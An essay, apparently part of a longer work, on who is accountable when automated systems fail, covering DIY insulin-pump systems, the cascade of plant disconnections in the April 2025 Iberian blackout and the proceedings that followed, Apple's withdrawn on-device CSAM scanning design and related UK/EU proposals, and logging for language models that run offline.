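Some patients built their own automated systems rather than wait for manufacturers. In 2015 Dana Lewis, Scott Leibrand and other volunteers released OpenAPS, instructions and code for connecting a glucose sensor, a small computer and an insulin pump. Loop, which runs on an iPhone, followed in 2016. Early users needed old Medtronic pumps with a security weakness that let other devices send commands to the pump. Medtronic recalled those pumps in 2019 because an attacker could do the same.

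The evidence for these systems is better than their origins might suggest. Besides Burnside's trial, *Analysis of “Hybrid Closed Loop Using a Do-It-Yourself Artificial Pancreas System”* (Wilkinson and de Bock, 2023) discusses a four-week randomised trial of AndroidAPS, a version for Android phones, with only 20 participants. Their results were similar to those with commercial systems and raised no safety concerns. *A Real-World Prospective Study of the Safety and Effectiveness of the Loop* (Lum, Bailey and colleagues, 2021) followed 558 new Loop users for six months, and their time in range rose from 67% to 73%. The study had no comparison group, and people who build their own systems are probably more skilled and motivated than most patients.

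In May 2019 the FDA warned against using unauthorised combinations of devices after one patient's system misinterpreted the sensor's signal and repeatedly gave too much insulin. The patient needed medical treatment. American regulators mainly control companies that make and distribute devices, and European rules mainly apply to devices that someone supplies to others or puts into service. Neither approach is well suited to a patient who assembles a system from published code for personal use.

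Even so, the user fairly clearly controls such a system, because they chose it, set its limits and can read its code and log. This comes close to meeting Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition, since the same person can understand the system and accept responsibility for using it. Lauwaert and Oimann's argument about deployment is also more convincing here than for the passenger in a self-driving car. Compensation is the weak point, because volunteers who give away code have usually disclaimed liability, and strict liability in American law generally applies to commercial sellers. A user whose system fails because of a bug may have nobody to sue, unless a commercial pump or sensor was also defective.

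Children have not accepted the risk themselves. A parent may build the system, but a teacher or nurse has to respond when its alarm sounds at school. *A scoping review of Do-It-Yourself Automated Insulin Delivery system (DIY AID) use* includes a survey of 104 American school nurses about whether they should be responsible for such systems. It would be unfair to blame a nurse for a failure in software that nobody had explained to her. The parent could reasonably provide written instructions for switching the pump to its ordinary mode, which the nurse could follow without understanding the algorithm.

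Tidepool, a non-profit organisation, made Loop accountable in a more conventional way by taking responsibility for a version of it and applying to the FDA. The application's main clinical evidence came from a 15-month observational study of people using the patient-built system. The FDA cleared Tidepool Loop in January 2023, and Diabeloop, a commercial competitor, later used it as the existing product to which DBLG2 was substantially equivalent. Since 2025 the company Sequel has sold a pump, twiist, that uses Tidepool's algorithm. The pump's manufacturer must investigate complaints and report injuries, while people who build Loop themselves still rely on volunteers.

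## The 2025 Iberian blackout and devices that disconnect themselves

Devices on an electricity grid can affect everyone connected to it, whereas a faulty insulin pump usually harms one patient. At 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power after wind and solar plants disconnected themselves in quick succession. The blackout affected more than 50 million people, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. It lasted up to 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in parts of Spain, and may have contributed to at least eight deaths, from causes such as generator fumes and the failure of a home ventilator.

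The devices followed fixed rules and did not use machine learning. Most of them were protecting the plants they belonged to, and some acted as the law allowed. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of experts from grid operators and regulators to investigate. The panel published a factual report in October 2025 and a 472-page final report in March 2026.

### How a plant disconnects itself

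Excessive voltage can damage a power plant's insulation and electronics, so a *protective relay* measures the voltage at one point in the plant. If the voltage stays above a pre-set limit for a set time, the relay opens a circuit breaker to disconnect the equipment. Solar panels and many wind turbines connect to the grid through *inverters*, which convert their output into the grid's alternating current. An inverter's software makes a similar check.

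Some Spanish plants were set to disconnect as soon as the voltage exceeded their limit. Under typical settings in IEEE 1547, an American standard for small generators, a generator must stop supplying the grid within 0.16 seconds if the voltage exceeds 120% of normal, and many have two seconds if it exceeds 110%. If a surge takes the voltage to 115% for half a second, a generator with a two-second delay stays connected, while one with the same 110% limit and no delay disconnects.

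The point where the relay measures voltage also matters. A plant may connect to Spain's 400-kilovolt (kV) network through a transformer that lowers the voltage to 220 kV on the plant's side. Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, note that each automatic adjustment of the transformer's ratio typically takes 30 to 120 seconds. If the ratio was right for a grid at 390 kV and the grid rises to 418 kV before the transformer adjusts, the plant's side reaches about 236 kV, which is 7% above normal, while the grid is only 4.5% above normal. A relay on the plant's side may therefore disconnect the plant while the voltage in the grid operator's control room still looks acceptable.

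### Why the voltage kept rising

In an alternating-current grid, some energy flows back and forth between equipment and the network without doing useful work. Engineers call this *reactive power*. Equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage nearby, and equipment that supplies it raises the voltage. Long power lines supply it when lightly loaded. Conventional power stations can vary how much they absorb, and grid operators can also connect *shunt reactors*, large coils that absorb it.

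Spanish rules required wind and solar plants to keep a fixed ratio between their reactive power and their useful output, whatever the voltage. At a typical ratio, a plant absorbed about 0.2 megavars of reactive power for each megawatt (MW) of output, so if plants cut their output by 500 MW, they absorbed about 100 megavars less and the voltage rose. A plant that disconnected completely stopped absorbing any reactive power, so the voltage rose further and could cause neighbouring plants to disconnect.

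### The last half-hour

Two episodes of *oscillation*, a rhythmic swing in power and frequency, preceded the blackout. The first ran from 12:03 to 12:08, and the panel traced it to unstable power converters in southern Spain. In the second, from 12:19 to 12:22, the Iberian grid swung against the rest of Europe. Spanish and French operators followed an agreed procedure, reducing Spain's exports and switching on more lines. This stopped the oscillations but left the lines carrying less power, which raised the voltage.

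Operators had disconnected some shunt reactors when the voltage dipped during the oscillations. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a briefing on the final report, states that about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected at 12:32. Someone had to decide to connect the rest and then do so manually, in the short time shown in the table.

| Time | Event | Size |
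|---|---|---|
| From 12:32:00 | Large wind and solar plants reduce their output | About 500 MW |
| From 12:32:00 | Small wind and solar plants reduce their output or disconnect | 208 MW |
| From 12:32:00 | Net demand rises, partly because rooftop solar systems disconnect | 317 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects wind and solar plants | 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants at two substations near Badajoz disconnect | 727 MW |
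| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect | 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe | |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect | |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France stops | |

The losses excluding the first row total about 2,500 MW, a tenth of Spain's demand. The continental grid keeps reserves for the sudden loss of 3,000 MW, so a loss of this size would not normally cause a blackout. But this time, each disconnection also raised the voltage and triggered others.

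The last automatic defence was *load shedding*, in which relays cut off some customers when the grid's frequency falls too low. The relays worked as designed, but they were meant for a shortage of power. Cutting off customers can raise the voltage further because the lines then carry less power. The panel's simulations also showed that more *inertia*, the stabilising effect of heavy spinning generators, would not have kept the Iberian grid synchronised with Europe's.

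The grid lost synchronism 22 seconds after the disconnection near Granada. Albustami and Taha cite the panel's finding that manual voltage control was too slow for the final 38 seconds. Some automatic equipment responds within a tenth of a second, and according to the panel's simulations, larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. People had to put the protection in place beforehand, as at Knight Capital.

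### Which plants disconnected too early

Spanish plants had to stay connected until the grid voltage reached 435 or 440 kV, depending on when they entered service. But Spain allowed the grid to run at up to 435 kV at times, so some plants could lawfully disconnect as soon as the voltage passed the grid's highest permitted level.

Other plants disconnected too early. Digital Substation, a trade publication, reports that at least ten disconnections did not comply with the requirements. Some relays had limits that were too low, some acted without a delay, and some measured the voltage far from the plant's grid connection. The panel could not classify every disconnection as lawful or premature because much of the evidence was missing.

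The first large disconnection, near Granada, is the best documented. ESIG's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025), a presentation of the factual report, gives the voltage on the transmission side of the transformer as 417.9 kV, far below 435 kV. But the relay measured voltage on the plant side, where it exceeded the relay's setting. The relay could have worked as its owner intended and still have disconnected the plants too early for the grid.

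Modern Power Systems reports that when the plants at one substation near Badajoz disconnected, one recorder showed 435.4 kV, which is just above the lower legal limit. However, the recorder calculates each value from a short stretch of measurements, so the figure might include the rise that the disconnection caused. If so, the plants may have disconnected below the limit. In October 2025 the panel still did not know why the plants at either substation had disconnected.

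The panel knew even less about the third group, so the ten violations are a minimum. T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* reports that the panel could not establish the cause of most of these disconnections. Plant data put their total size at about 930 MW, but the fall in the grid's frequency implied more than 1,100 MW. For rooftop systems, the panel had data from two inverter manufacturers, which showed that the systems tended to disconnect when the transmission voltage rose. Neither the national operator nor the local distribution companies could monitor most of these systems.

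### Harm from many separate decisions

Suppose the grid is at 430 kV and four plants, A to D, disconnect at 431, 433, 435 and 437 kV. Each disconnection raises the voltage by 2 kV. A rise of 1 kV disconnects all four plants and leaves the grid at 439 kV. If the rules require plants to stay connected up to 435 kV, C and D have complied. If A or B had been set to disconnect at 440 kV, C and D would have stayed connected. The grid operator could also have prevented all four disconnections by holding the voltage at 425 kV.

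The owner of A can truthfully say that most of the harm would not have happened if B had followed the rules, and the owner of B can say the same about A. Both can also blame the operator. Although people chose every setting and could have predicted what each device would do, nobody chose the combination of settings. In Spain the settings belonged to many companies and households, and EPRI, an American research institute, notes that many renewable plants connected to the grid through substations owned by third parties.

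Owners also had little incentive to stay connected, so the disconnection settings cannot be left to them. If a 50 MW plant disconnects for an hour when electricity costs €20 per megawatt-hour, its owner loses €1,000, whereas a damaged transformer could cost millions. On the day of the blackout the wholesale price was slightly negative, so disconnecting cost some owners almost nothing. An employers' organisation estimated that the blackout cost the economy €1.6 billion, but no plant owner could expect to pay more than a small part of that.

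### Whom each side blamed

The Spanish government's June 2025 report concluded that the blackout had several causes, including miscalculations by the system operator, according to Industrial News' *Iberia blackout caused by ‘overvoltage’ and ‘chain reaction’ says Spain*. Europa Press' *La AN archiva la investigación sobre el apagón* adds that Red Eléctrica, which runs Spain's transmission grid, had scheduled ten conventional plants that could control voltage, the lowest number that year. Several of them did not respond properly, and at least one supplied reactive power when it should have absorbed it. Other plants then disconnected, some apparently improperly.

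Red Eléctrica (2025) argued in its own report, published that week, that the events went far beyond the *N-1 criterion*, the rule that a grid must survive the loss of any single component. The company's chief of operations said there would have been no blackout if the conventional plants had done their job, and that one more gas plant would have made no difference. Red Eléctrica again denied wrongdoing after the panel's final report, according to PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report*.

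The generating companies replied that Red Eléctrica already knew about the voltage problems. Their association pointed to surges on 16, 22 and 24 April and held Red Eléctrica solely responsible. A conventional plant in Andalusia had also become unavailable the evening before the blackout. Red Eléctrica replaced it overnight but decided in the morning that it did not need a replacement for the rest of the day. Renewable-energy associations noted, in a statement that Strategic Energy published, that their plants were not legally allowed to help control the voltage.

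The renewable plants' defence is convincing about their fixed ratio, but it does not excuse relays set below the legal limits. Red Eléctrica and the conventional generators share the blame. Only Red Eléctrica could both see most of the grid and schedule more plants, so it bears much of the responsibility for leaving too little margin. But it did not choose the relay settings, and it was entitled to expect the plants it had scheduled to absorb reactive power.

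### Courts and regulators

José Luis Calama, a judge at Spain's National Court, opened a criminal investigation into possible cyberterrorism. Police examined 8,028 recordings and 1,296 emails from Red Eléctrica's control centres and found no mention of an attack. Calama closed the case on 12 January 2026. He said that once he had ruled out a crime, he should not keep looking for the cause (El País, *La Audiencia Nacional archiva la causa sobre el gran apagón de 2025*, 2026). He considered what remained to be essentially an administrative and civil dispute between the companies (Diari Més, *La Audiencia Nacional archiva la investigación por el apagón general*).

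The CNMC, Spain's energy and competition regulator, handled the administrative cases. On 17 April 2026 it opened a "very serious" case against Red Eléctrica over how the company had scheduled power plants for the day of the blackout, and 19 "serious" cases over plants belonging to Iberdrola, Endesa, Naturgy and other companies. Nació Digital's *La CNMC obre nous expedients sancionadors a 35 empreses per l'apagada* reports 35 more cases a week later, including a very serious one involving the company that runs the Almaraz and Trillo nuclear plants. The CNMC then opened a third very serious case, against Iberdrola, for possibly reducing output without permission or repeatedly failing to make plants available (El Món's *Nou expedient sancionador a Iberdrola per l'apagada general del 2025*).

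Libertad Digital's *La CNMC abre expediente a Red Electrica por infracción "muy grave"* (2026) quotes the regulator's warning that the cases do not in themselves attribute the blackout to these companies. The CNMC can fine a company for breaking a rule without showing that the violation caused the blackout. It can therefore avoid the puzzle of plants A to D, but a fine does not determine who owes compensation.

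The proceedings are slow. In June 2026, Economía Digital's *El relevo de Cani Fernández en la CNMC deja en el aire* (2026) put the possible fines at €558 million. By October, the CNMC expected to close about fifty cases in March 2027 and to leave Red Eléctrica's until last, according to Qué!'s *Las multas de la CNMC por el gran apagón eléctrico* (2026). On 3 December 2026, El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026) reported that the regulator had calculated its first proposed fines, for minor infringements, and might downgrade some serious cases to minor ones. A minor infringement carries a maximum fine of €600,000, according to Qué!'s *La CNMC prepara las primeras multas por el apagón* (2026).

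The CNMC is also judging companies under rules that it helped oversee. It had confirmed that the grid could occasionally reach 435 kV, and the panel criticised the regulatory framework as well as the companies. That does not make the cases unfair, but the CNMC is poorly placed to decide how much its own rules contributed to the blackout.

### Rules, tests and records

The main tool for overseeing these devices is the *grid code*, a set of technical rules for plants that connect to the grid. European regulations set many of the requirements, and national procedures fill in the details. Before a plant starts operating, its owner normally has to show through tests, simulations or certificates that it complies. This certification lets authorities decide how a relay will behave years before it has to act.

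Conventional generators in Spain could pass their compliance test even if they responded too slowly to a sudden change in voltage. Under P.O. 7.4, a procedure dating from 2000, these plants had to supply or absorb an amount of reactive power that depended on the voltage. Red Eléctrica checked 12 samples an hour, and a plant passed if nine of them met the requirement. If the samples were evenly spaced, they were five minutes apart, so the whole cascade could have happened between two of them. The procedure did not state how quickly a plant had to respond, and there was no financial penalty for failing.

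On the morning of the blackout, several large generators met the requirement in fewer than 75% of their samples. The panel reported this but did not decide whether the generators had broken the rules, since some might have been exempt. Even a plant that met the requirement in every sample could have responded too slowly to help.

Better tests would cover how devices behave together. Albustami and Taha developed a method that estimates the voltage at each relay after a possible disturbance and predicts which plants would disconnect next. They tested it on simulated grids, including one with 2,000 connection points that reproduced the mechanism of the Iberian blackout. The method flagged every event that caused a second disconnection within the period studied, and no plant it classified as safe then disconnected. These results are promising, but the real grid is harder because operators often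 do not know a relay's setting or where it measures the voltage. The method can classify such plants as having too little data, which at least gives operators a list of settings to check.

Investigators also need records from many places. *Phasor measurement units* record voltage and frequency many times a second and timestamp the readings using satellite time, so investigators can put events from different sites in order, as in financial markets. Spain had too few of these units for investigators to reconstruct the oscillations fully, and smaller plants and local networks often had no comparable records.

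Existing data were also hard to obtain. According to ESIG, several Spanish distribution and generating companies delayed the investigation by being slow to provide good data, and some information was still missing when the factual report appeared. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* lists letters sent to the Spanish ministry and Red Eléctrica about the data. Like air accident investigators, the panel did not assign liability. But its members included three employees of the CNMC, which could fine the companies. The companies may therefore have had more reason to be cautious than a witness to a plane crash, which makes a clear legal duty to hand over data especially important.

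### What has changed

Spain made one of the most important changes on 12 June 2025, when it revised P.O. 7.4 to let renewable plants help control the voltage. The panel later recommended that generators do this wherever possible, instead of keeping a fixed ratio. The new procedure does not by itself change the settings of existing plants, so the benefit depends on how many owners switch to voltage control.

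Red Eléctrica has also run the grid more cautiously since the blackout, keeping more gas, nuclear and hydroelectric plants in operation. By April 2026 it estimated the cost at €666 million, or about 4 cents a day for a typical household on the regulated tariff. Consumers pay this cost, which is more than all the fines then thought possible combined. Automatic control might eventually do the same job more cheaply.

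The panel made 21 recommendations. It wanted grid operators to automate shunt reactors and check the protection settings of power plants, and it called for rules requiring small solar systems to stay connected during brief surges. Operators should investigate every unexpected disconnection, even on a normal day, because doing so may expose a badly set relay long before it contributes to a blackout. After a major incident, companies should be ready to provide standardised data within 24 hours.

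These recommendations are voluntary, and the panel has no mandate to check whether anyone follows them, which is a serious weakness. A blackout in south-eastern Europe in 2024 had similar causes, and the panel had to amend two recommendations from that investigation to cover the faster rise in voltage seen in Spain. National regulators could make the most important recommendations binding, starting with checks of existing relays. These checks would cost little compared with €666 million.

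### A national limit on a shared grid

Portugal lost all its power in the blackout even though it had a lower voltage limit than Spain. Voltage seems better suited to national rules than frequency, because it varies from place to place, while frequency is normally the same across the whole continental grid and countries have to manage it together. European rules set a normal range of 380 to 420 kV for 400 kV grids. Portugal kept to the upper limit of 420 kV, but Spain allowed 435 kV under a 1998 procedure. No Portuguese plants disconnected until 12:33:18, seconds before the country lost power.

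The panel recommended that Spain apply the European range strictly. A maximum of 420 kV would give operators a margin of 15 to 20 kV, because plants are required to stay connected up to 435 or 440 kV. Keeping to the lower limit would require more equipment or more plants to absorb reactive power, so Spain would pay for protection that also benefits Portugal. This is a good reason to set the limit at European level, since a country deciding alone has little reason to consider its neighbour's losses.

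European law already makes investigation a shared task. TSCNET's *Expert Panel Final Report on 28 April 2025 Blackout* explains that experts from Austria and Hungary, which the blackout did not affect, led the panel, and that the regional centres that coordinate Europe's grids carried out a separate inquiry. But penalties remain national, so Portugal's regulator cannot fine a Spanish plant for a badly set relay.

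Portugal controlled its own connection to Spain. It did not resume electricity imports until 8 May, and limited them for several days after that. But it could not cut itself off permanently without losing the benefits of a larger grid. On the evening of the blackout, for example, a line from Spain helped Portugal restore its own supply.

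## Apple's plan to scan photos on the phone

In August 2021 Apple announced a system in which iPhones would compare photos with a list of known child sexual abuse material (CSAM) before uploading them to iCloud Photos, Apple's online photo storage. Apple would learn nothing about a customer's photos until many of them had matched. Investigators of the Iberian blackout struggled to get records from the companies that held them, but most of the records in Apple's system would have been unreadable even to Apple. Apple never switched the system on, so there is no failure to investigate, but it published an unusually detailed design meant to make decisions on a private device both confidential and accountable.

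### How the matching would have worked

Most technology companies that look for such images search their own servers. They cannot do this if customers encrypt their photos before uploading them. *Client-side scanning* moves the search to the customer's device, where the photos are still readable.

The search relies on a *perceptual hash*, a short fingerprint of an image that usually stays the same if someone resizes or slightly crops it. Child-safety organisations keep fingerprints of known abuse images, so a company can look for copies without possessing the originals, which would be a crime in many countries. Apple's fingerprinting software, NeuralHash, could find only copies of those known images.

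According to Apple's (2021) security review of the plan, the phone would compute each photo's fingerprint and compare it with an encrypted list in the operating system. Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children Technology Summary* explains that a cryptographic technique, private set intersection, would hide the result from the phone's owner. The phone would encrypt the result and a low-resolution copy of the photo in a *safety voucher*, then upload the voucher with the photo.

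Apple could open the matching vouchers only when an account had 30 matches. *Threshold secret sharing* enforced this limit. Two points determine a straight line, but infinitely many lines pass through a single point. Similarly, 30 points determine a polynomial curve of degree 29, but 29 points do not. If the curve conceals an account's key and each matching voucher supplies one point, Apple can calculate the key from 30 matches but learn nothing about it from 29. Phones would also upload some fake vouchers so that Apple could not count an account's matches before the account reached the threshold. In *Technical Assessment of CSAM Detection*, which Apple published, the cryptographer Benny Pinkas confirmed that everything would stay encrypted below the threshold.

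Above the threshold, Apple's servers would check the low-resolution copies with a second fingerprinting method, and an Apple employee would then look at them. If the copies showed abuse, the employee would close the account and report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American organisation that works with the police. The phone would make millions of small decisions without review, but an employee would have time to consider carefully whether to report someone, which could ruin that person's life.

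### Why a threshold reduces false accusations

Apple compared 100 million ordinary photos with NCMEC's list and found three false matches. It found none among about 500,000 pornographic images of adults. To be cautious, it assumed an error rate of one in a million, about 33 times the measured rate, though Apple described this margin as two orders of magnitude, or 100 times. On that assumption, it said, a threshold of 30 matches would keep the chance of wrongly flagging any given account below one in a trillion.

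The calculation depends on false matches being independent, meaning that one does not make another more likely. An account with *n* innocent photos, each with a chance *p* of matching falsely, has an average of λ = *n* × *p* false matches. When λ is small, the chance of at least *k* false matches is roughly λ^*k* / *k*!, where *k*! means 1 × 2 × … × *k*. At Apple's assumed error rate, an account with 10,000 photos has a λ of 0.01. The table shows what would happen with a billion such accounts.

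| Matches needed | Chance of wrongly flagging one account | Accounts wrongly flagged out of a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 10 million |
| 2 | 1 in 20,000 | 50,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 6 million | About 165 |
| 5 | 1 in 1.2 trillion | Almost certainly none |
| 30 | Far below 1 in a trillion | Almost certainly none |

A threshold of five would therefore have met Apple's target for accounts of this size. Apple chose 30 partly because it assumed that every photo library was larger than the largest actual one. By the same calculation, a threshold of 30 would meet the target even for a library of nearly six million photos.

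The independence assumption, which Apple did not state, is doubtful. People often take several nearly identical photos, and Apple designed NeuralHash to give such photos the same fingerprint. Suppose the 10,000 photos were 333 bursts of 30 near-copies, and each burst matched or failed to match as a whole. One falsely matching burst would then be enough to reach the threshold, and the chance of flagging the account would rise to about 1 in 3,000. Few people have such a library, but the example shows how much the protection depends on independence. Deliberate false matches are not independent either, and within two days of NeuralHash's code becoming public, people had shown that they could produce such matches. In both situations, the protection would have come mainly from the second fingerprint and the human reviewer, who would not, for example, report someone for 30 pictures of the same beach.

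### Letting outsiders check the list

Apple could not inspect the images on the list, because NCMEC is the only non-governmental organisation in the United States that may legally possess them. Apple therefore had to allow for someone adding an unrelated image, such as one of a political protest, by mistake or under pressure. Its first safeguard was to use only fingerprints that child-safety organisations in at least two jurisdictions had supplied independently, so no single government could add an image through an organisation it controlled.

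Apple also wanted to prove that it was not giving certain people a different list. It would build the list into the operating system, which is the same worldwide, and would never update it separately. For each version, it would publish a *root hash*, a number calculated from the whole list. Unlike a perceptual hash, this cryptographic hash changes completely if anyone alters a single entry. Users could compare the published number with the one in their phone's settings. An outside auditor could visit Apple to check that every fingerprint came from organisations in two jurisdictions.

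Apple argued that even if someone added an innocent image to the list, its reviewers would see that the matching photos did not show abuse. A government would therefore have to corrupt the reviewers as well as the list.

These safeguards were better than the usual ones for scanning on company servers, where the public can see very little of how companies and child-safety organisations compile their lists. But the root hash would have shown only that everyone had the same list. If organisations in two jurisdictions had both supplied the fingerprint of a protest photo, it would have been on every phone, and the root hashes would still have matched. The auditor would not have noticed, because the audit did not include looking at the images.

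### The case against scanning phones

*Bugs in our Pockets*, by fourteen computer scientists and security specialists (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), argued that no form of client-side scanning could be safe. They objected, among other things, that secrecy is incompatible with accountability. They thought users should eventually learn what a system had scanned, matched and disclosed, and that qualified outsiders should be able to examine the listed images under legal protection, but Apple's plan allowed neither.

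They also doubted that Apple could stop governments from using the system to search for other kinds of images. They asked what Apple would do if Russia and Belarus submitted a list, since friendly governments could work together to satisfy the two-jurisdiction rule. Apple had already moved Chinese customers' iCloud data to data centres controlled by a state-owned company, and had removed an opposition voting app from its Russian store. Apple said it would refuse any request to add other kinds of images, but this was only a promise, and a government can put pressure on a company that sells phones or employs people in its territory.

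The paper's main objection was that the scanner would be on the phone. Apple intended to scan only photos being uploaded to iCloud, but a small change to the software would let it search photos the owner had never shared. Searches are normally expensive, which limits how often governments use them. An American wiretap cost $119,000 on average in 2020, whereas searching a million more phones with an existing scanner would cost almost nothing. The paper gives the example of Green Dam, software that China required on new computers from 2009. The authorities presented it as a pornography filter, but it also reported political and religious keywords. Faults in its code let any website a user visited take control of the computer.

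Apple's safeguards address the fear of secret changes fairly well, because researchers could inspect the code and compare the root hashes. They do little against a government that openly passes a law requiring phones to search for something else. Green Dam shows that this danger is real, though it does not prove that democracies would pass such a law.

Abelson and colleagues also questioned how useful the system would be. Most abuse material had been video for some years, but Apple planned to look only for known still images, and anyone could avoid the scan by switching off iCloud Photos. Even so, they praised Apple for publishing the design in advance and for delaying the launch after outsiders found weaknesses in the matching.

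### Why Apple withdrew, and what child-safety groups replied

Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022. The digital-rights group EFF quotes Apple's statement that companies could protect children without "combing through personal data". MacRumors' *Apple Provides Further Clarity on Why It Abandoned Plan to Detect CSAM* (2023) reports that the child-safety group Heat Initiative then demanded that Apple "detect, report, and remove" abuse images from iCloud.

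TidBITS's *Apple Explains Pullback from CSAM Photo-Scanning* (2023) quotes Erik Neuenschwander, Apple's director of user privacy and child safety, agreeing with much of what Apple's critics had argued. He wrote that Apple could not build the system without endangering its users' security and privacy, and that scanning for one kind of content could create demand to search for others.

The case for detection starts with the harm to the children in the images, who suffer again each time someone shares or views them. West Virginia's attorney general made this argument when he sued Apple in February 2026. The state alleges that Apple made only 267 reports to NCMEC in 2023, while Google made 1.47 million, according to *Apple allowed child sexual abuse materials on iCloud for years* (Maruf, 2026). Apple pointed to Communication Safety, a feature that blurs nude images on children's devices and warns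 the child.

The number of reports depends on how hard a company looks as well as on how much material its customers have. It doesn't measure how many children the reports helped, and Abelson and colleagues complained that there were no proper statistics on how many led to investigations or convictions. Still, Google made about 5,500 times as many reports as Apple, and a difference in customers is unlikely to explain most of the gap. Communication Safety may stop a child from sending a new image, but it does nothing about copies of old ones. Apple's decision protected its customers' privacy, but it also left some children, who had no say in it, with less protection.

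Victims have had difficulty holding Apple responsible for not looking for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) on iCloud. *Judge dismisses $32.8 billion iCloud CSAM lawsuit against Apple* (Chawake, 2026) reports that a federal judge rejected a proposed class action in July 2026. According to iClarified's *Apple Wins Dismissal of $32.8 Billion iCloud CSAM Lawsuit* (2026), the dismissal was based on Section 230, the law that generally protects American online services from liability for what their users post. West Virginia's lawsuit focuses instead on Apple's own design decisions. Legal Newsline's *W.Va. CSAM suit against Apple remanded back to state court* reports that Apple failed to keep the case in federal court and is appealing.

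### Errors that nobody could count

In the earlier cases, logs helped investigators find out what had gone wrong. Apple's privacy protections would have prevented some investigation of this kind. Neither Apple nor the phone's owner could have counted the false matches in an account that was below the threshold.

Suppose the real error rate had been one in 10,000, 100 times worse than Apple assumed. An account with 10,000 photos would have averaged one false match, far below the threshold of 30, so the problem would not have shown up in most accounts. It would have appeared first in very large accounts, because one with 300,000 photos would have averaged 30 false matches. Apple said it might adjust the threshold as it continued to measure errors, but it would have had to measure them mainly on test photos, because the in-service monitoring that regulators want for cars and insulin pumps would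 have been largely impossible.

Anyone Apple wrongly reported would also have had trouble proving the mistake. They would have had the original photos but no record of which ones had matched. The law would have stopped them from examining the listed images, so they would probably have needed a court to obtain the evidence.

Keeping data on the phone protects the owner from the company, hackers and unjustified police searches. It can also leave a regulator with nothing to inspect, but a central log of everyone's scans would create much of the surveillance the design was meant to avoid. In the Tesla case, by contrast, the car sent its crash record to the manufacturer, and the victims struggled to obtain it. A log on the device that the owner can choose to share, like the dose history in many insulin apps, seems a better compromise when the owner is the person who might be harmed. It works less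 well when the owner may be the offender, who would delete it.

### British and European proposals

Britain now wants phones to block images rather than report them. In June 2026 the government gave Apple and Google three months to stop children from taking, sharing or viewing nude images on their devices. The Home Office complained in *New plans to stop children taking, sharing or viewing nude images* that existing detection did not cover the camera or most other companies' apps. On 9 September the government decided the companies had not done enough. Its *UK to have world's strongest online child safety laws* (2026) announced legislation to turn nudity filters on by default until a user proves they are an adult. It cites the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, which found that 91% of the abuse reports it recorded in 2024 included images children had made of themselves.

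The Straits Times' *Britain to make Apple, Google block nude images on kids' devices* (2026) quotes support from the children's charity NSPCC and criticism from Big Brother Watch, a privacy group that objects to digital identity checks and "surveillance software". It adds that the government gave no precise timetable.

A filter that only blocks images cannot cause a false report to the police. But it has to judge new images, which is much harder than recognising copies of known ones. If it wrongly blocked one ordinary photo in 1,000, a teenager who took 20 photos a day would lose one about every seven weeks. Losing a holiday photo would hardly matter, but the loss could be serious if the photo showed a rash and was meant for a doctor. Phones could count blocked images and successful complaints without storing or sending any pictures, so that regulators can estimate the error rate. The age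 check may be the greater privacy risk, because it could require adults to hand over identity documents.

In May 2022, the European Commission proposed letting authorities order online services to scan their users' content, including encrypted messages. Mondaq's *Chat Control* reports that EU governments considered scanning messages on the user's device before encryption, with the user's consent, but could not agree. A temporary law that let companies scan voluntarily lapsed in April 2026. In July, the Council, which represents the governments, reinstated it until April 2028, although the Parliament had twice voted against it.

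The permanent law is still under negotiation. The Council wants companies to be free to scan all users, while the Parliament wants mandatory scanning limited to suspects (Meister, 2026, *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase*). Breyer, who campaigns against the proposal, reports in *Chat Control 2.0 Trilogue Update* (2026) that talks on 29 September ended without a deal. Negotiators expect the round on 8 December 2026 to be the last, according to TechRadar's *Chat Control*.

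Before that round, more than 600 scientists urged negotiators to support the Parliament. They said nobody could build a detector with an error rate below a few per cent for grooming or previously unknown images. Even a 1% rate would produce 10 million false alarms in a billion innocent messages, while Apple's measured rate for known images would produce about 30. The Internet Watch Foundation replies that scanning only suspects would be a mistake, given the scale of the abuse.

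The charity is right that the Parliament's approach would miss offenders whom nobody suspects. But the approach helps accountability, because a court order identifies the suspect, gives reasons and leaves a record that a lawyer can later challenge, while scanning everyone produces no such record for each person.

### Language models that run on the owner's device

People can also download a language model, a program that generates text in response to questions, and run it on their own computer or phone. The maker can record conversations and withdraw a faulty version when the model runs on its servers, but it can't see the questions or answers when the model runs locally. Running a model locally is valuable for a clinic with confidential records or a ship without an internet connection. But if the model gives dangerous advice, the only evidence may be on the user's device, and logging duties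 such as those in the EU's AI Act do little unless whoever runs the device keeps the log.

In *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge*, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026) tested such a system on a Raspberry Pi 5, a computer about the size of a bank card. Their company develops software in this area. They blocked the computer's network access, gave 950 Wikipedia passages to three sizes of the Qwen2.5 model, and then asked 300 questions. The passages contained the answers to 100 of them. Another 100 were on the same subjects, but the relevant passage didn't contain the answer. The rest were on other subjects.

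The medium and large models both answered 75 of the 100 answerable questions correctly, though the large one was more concise. The medium model typically took 22 seconds per question and the large one 50, so a person had time to check each answer. The main difficulty was detecting unsupported answers. With extra checks, the large model declined almost every question on other subjects, but it still answered 16 of the 100 questions whose relevant passage didn't contain the answer.

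The log recorded which passages the system had retrieved, how closely they matched the question, what the model answered, and how well the passages supported that answer according to a separate program. It also showed whether the collection of passages had passed its security checks. An investigator could use these records to work out what information the model had and why the system answered or declined. The records could not show what the model had learned in training.

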